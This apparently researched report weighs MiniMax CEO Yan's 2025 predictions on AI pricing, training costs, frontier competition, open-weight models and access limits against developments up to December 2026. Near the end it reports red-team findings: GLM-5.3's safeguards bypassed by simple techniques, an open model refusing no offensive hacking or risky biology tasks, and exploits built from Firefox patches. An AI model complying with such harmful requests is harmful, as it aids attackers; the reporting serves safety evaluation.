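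Yan told investors in August that MiniMax could cut prices and still improve its margin, and that growth would increase profit as long as the company made some money on each token. Revenue was growing quickly, and August's sales, multiplied by 12, came to more than $800 million, according to 字母榜. But Yan gave no date for making a profit, and one Chinese broker cited by 范 expects adjusted losses every year until 2028. If investors lose patience before MiniMax makes a profit, it will have to charge more or do less research, so its prices could rise even while its costs per token fall.

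### Model size and training cost

Yan said in the speech that model sizes had hardly grown in the previous year and a half. Over the next year and a half, MiniMax's grew sixfold, from 456 billion parameters in M1 to 2.74 trillion in M4. Active parameters, which matter more for speed, grew only 1.4-fold, less than the doubling in chip performance that Yan would have expected in that time. This fits his argument better, although MiniMax first cut active parameters to 9.8 billion in M2 and then increased them almost sevenfold in about 14 months. Yan expected model growth to be limited because people dislike slow models. But 爱范儿's reviewers got about 120 tokens a second from M4, so better engineering seems to have let MiniMax enlarge the model while keeping it fast.

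The forecast that training one model would not cost significantly more looks doubtful for MiniMax. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens of text, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than M1's extra round of training alone. If MiniMax trained M4 on the same amount of text, this stage would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning took another 20%, which would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁵, or eight times the figure for M2.

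At the chip speed and rental price assumed for M1, that increase would raise the cost from roughly $2.5 million to $20 million. Even if chips doubled in speed every 18 months at the same hourly price, the cost would have risen almost fivefold. MiniMax may have trained M4 on less text, but it would have had to cut the text by seven-eighths to keep computation from rising, which is unlikely for its most capable model. The increase from M1 is probably smaller, because M1's full cost includes training the older model it was built on.

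Yan's related claim, that most of the extra compute goes into research rather than into any single model, is better supported. On this rough estimate, training M4 cost about 7% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. MiniMax spent more on research and development in those six months than in all of 2025, when it spent $253 million.

Cheaper inference can even encourage this spending, because every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning is inference. Yan said in the interview reported by 字母榜 that MiniMax wants to use what it saves on inference to do more of this training.

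The leading American companies spend far more than MiniMax. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and other infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At its July to September rate, Anthropic would spend about $20 billion in half a year, around 50 times what MiniMax spent on research and serving customers combined in the first half of 2026. The American totals also include experiments and serving customers, so they can't be used to tell whether the cost of training one model has risen. But they are evidence against Yan's conclusion that the gap between companies with more and less compute is narrowing.

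## Who supplies leading AI and who can use it, to December 2026

When Yan spoke in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI sold the strongest closed models, and most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open releases of that year as DeepSeek's R1 in January, Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, MiniMax's M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. Nobody had a monopoly, so Yan was predicting that this would continue.

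### Who leads on ability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models released at different times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. About a week later, on 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Hong also gave both models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

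Neither company leads in everything. In September, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law and chip design, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering, and they thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was a big improvement but still overrated. These results slightly support Yan's expectation that companies would specialise, but the same two companies hold most of the top places.

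The Chinese companies are close behind. 范 reports that in early September the top six models on Artificial Analysis's index, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, all came from outside China. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was seventh, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ninth, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 thirteenth, DeepSeek's V4 Pro fifteenth and MiniMax's M3 seventeenth. These rankings change quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September four closed models held the top places, followed by four open ones. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI released new models in the first three days of that month.

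Two companies lead in ability, and at least half a dozen others are within about six months of them. This is close to the "high single-digit number" of frontier developers that MiniMax's vice-president Xue expected.

### Revenue, usage and compute

AI companies differ much more in revenue than in the ability of their models. Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). MiniMax's sales in August were about $67 million, roughly 1/85 of that monthly figure. A company can be only a few months behind on tests and still earn far less than the leader, because customers with the most valuable work pay for the best model.

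Usage counts show almost the opposite. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported on 30 November that Chinese models received nine times as many weekly calls as foreign ones. This ratio depends heavily on where the calls are counted, and a count that missed the American companies' own apps and direct customers would greatly overstate the Chinese share. A cheap call also counts the same as an expensive one. The leader has changed too. Tencent's Hy4 preview was first in early September, and by late November DeepSeek had been first for five weeks.

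More suppliers offer open models than closed ones, but a few open models get most of the use. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantial suppliers of closed models and calls adoption of open ones "brutally concentrated".

Compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic spends far more on infrastructure than MiniMax can afford. Chinese companies have weaker chips, too. According to MiniMax, Huawei's 950DT has 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's GB300 and half the fast memory, so it would take about eight 950DTs to match one GB300 in raw calculation.

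No single company owns leading AI by any of these measures. Revenue and compute are concentrated in a few large American companies, while usage is spread across a larger group in which Chinese companies are strong.

### Are open-weight models catching up?

Yan's third reason for expecting no monopoly was that open models were catching up fast. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index that covers several years and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

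By this method the gap has no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index, up from its earlier estimate of three months and about seven points.

Open models did most of their catching up with closed ones before Yan's speech. SemiAnalysis compared the two on sets of tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. Yan was right that open models would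 stay close to the leading closed ones, but they have not narrowed the gap since then.

In the same analysis, the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private-benchmark gap may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most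 of 2025. This is some evidence that open models are catching up in cybersecurity, even if the general gap has not narrowed.

All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The true gap between the best open model and the best closed one is therefore larger than three months, but outsiders can't measure how much larger. The leaders may also give up some of their lead. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

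### Yan's last 5%

Yan's estimate has become more cautious. In December 2025 he told an investor from Scottish Mortgage that the best Chinese models reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. When asked for an update in the interview that 字母榜 reported in November 2026, he gave no new percentage. He said that the two countries' models had improved at about the same speed for three years, and that the last 5% might be much harder to achieve than the first 95%.

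A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how the index is scaled. A model eight points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index would have 95% of its score, but those eight points represent four months or more of progress, and the index has no natural zero. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 92% of Fable 5.2's score. The commercial importance of the gap depends on which tasks the weaker model can't do. If they are the hardest tasks in programming or science, customers may pay several times as much for a model that can do them.

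The best Chinese models also appear to cost more than a tenth as much as their American rivals. At September prices, they cost about a quarter as much per task as Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 60% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

### Can a company with little compute last?

MiniMax is a useful test of Yan's argument that skill and good ideas could make up for a shortage of chips. Investors first embraced this argument and then lost faith in it. MiniMax listed in January 2026 at HK$165 a share and closed its first day at HK$345. On 18 March the shares reached HK$1,330, which valued the company at about HK$410 billion, according to 范.

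MiniMax's share price fell almost 16% on 1 June, the day the company released M3 and raised its prices. In early July, a six-month ban on sales by early shareholders ended and many of them sold. By 27 July the shares had dropped to HK$186 and the company was worth about HK$60 billion, about 85% below its peak. The shares still cost more than in the initial public offering, so the fall is better evidence of the excitement in March than of MiniMax's chances of survival. After the company released its video model H3, the shares rose to HK$320.80 by 9 September.

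On 10 July, MiniMax set out to raise up to $2 billion by selling new shares at a discount (Dina, 2026, *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI*). That day, Yan told staff that he would take no salary "until the day we achieve AGI". He also promised shares worth 4% of the company to long-serving staff and 1% to a fund for open-source developers (Shen, 2026, *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*). Yan has used more than one test for AGI, so it is unclear when his pay would resume.

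At the rate of the first half of 2026, $2 billion would cover MiniMax's losses for more than three years, but it would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's infrastructure spending. MiniMax can probably afford to stay in the market for some time, but it can't spend enough to take the lead.

M4, released in December, is the best evidence that MiniMax can still compete. MiniMax reports that M4 leads both Chinese and open models on most of the tasks it tried, including programming, finance and chip design. Yan called M3 "very bad" and said M4 might be the best model in China, according to 陈. He attributed the recovery partly to having the whole company work on language models after M3, instead of a single department. If M4 does as well in wider use, it will support Yan's view that a company with limited compute can return to the lead among open models within six months. MiniMax has not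 matched Anthropic or OpenAI, which is harder.

It is also unclear how far such companies depend on the leaders. Metz's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies of Harvesting Its Data* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. If such copying, known as distillation, accounts for much of their progress, the leaders could slow their rivals by blocking it. It would also help explain why followers stay a few months behind and don't overtake.

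### How far open models have spread

Several suppliers do not guarantee wide access, because all of them could refuse the same customers. Open weights are the strongest protection against this, since a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model in September 2026, built by further training MiniMax's M3. Developers made about 300 variants of H3 within two weeks of its release, according to Yan. One, by the American company fal.ai, generates five seconds of video in three seconds, fast enough for live broadcasts that respond to viewers' requests. On 6 December, Yan said that H3 had passed 200 million downloads in four months, with about 26 a second over the previous 30 days. Many of those downloads are probably automatic, because a company's servers may fetch the same files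 repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller.

American companies use Chinese open models too. A report published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

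One argument for openness is that it helps people whom no large company would serve. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. DeepSeek also says that outside researchers can inspect open models, and that users can keep their data on their own machines and rely less on a single supplier, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

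However, few people can run the largest open models themselves. At one byte per parameter, M4's weights would fill about 2.7 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent such a model from a hosting company, though several hosts could compete to offer it. Users also can't rebuild these models from scratch. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases disclosed enough about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source. If the developers stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but fall further behind each month.

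### Limits on who can use the best models

Some Chinese developers have begun to withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights, and claims that the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). In December it published the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash four days after launch, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). It is withholding M4's weights until it and outside testers have finished safety evaluations, which it hopes will take only weeks, TechNode reported.

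TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek went further on 3 December, with a policy that sets conditions for opening its most capable models. DeepSeek would test each model without the safeguards of its online service, because the released weights do not include them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, a model weaker than the best existing open model can be released after ordinary checks. One that equals or beats the best open model needs further analysis and a committee's approval. One that equals the best closed models must also have a clear margin of safety, which DeepSeek would document internally. 观察者网 found that the policy had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December.

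These rules would have little effect on an open model that is well behind the closed leaders, and the most effect on one that catches up with them. If every open developer adopted the rules, open models could keep spreading, but the last few months of the gap between open and closed models would be harder to close.

American companies limit access as well. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but gives a less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, only to groups it has vetted, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026).

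The safety case for such limits is strongest in cybersecurity. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In their tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but there is other evidence. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on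 capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Lambert, who has long argued for open models, responded to a wave of serious security flaws in October with *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026)

A delay of a few months is useful only if defenders can use the strong models in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, and a small company or a hospital is more likely to get an open model than a place on Anthropic's list. A short delay before publication, with early access for many defenders, would keep most of the benefits of both open release and restricted access. Permanent restriction would let a few companies decide who may use the best AI, which is close to what Yan hoped to avoid.

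Access also depends on nationality and government policy. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they operate. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. Mozilla reports, however, that the US government considered a wider ban in the summer and decided against it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that China may also restrict foreign access to its open models.

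In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models because rising training costs make it more tempting to charge for exclusive access, and because the risks grow as the models improve. But Xi Jinping recommitted China to open-source AI at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and Schaefer thinks Beijing sees a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If she is right, much of the world's access to cheap, capable AI depends on a policy that Beijing could change.
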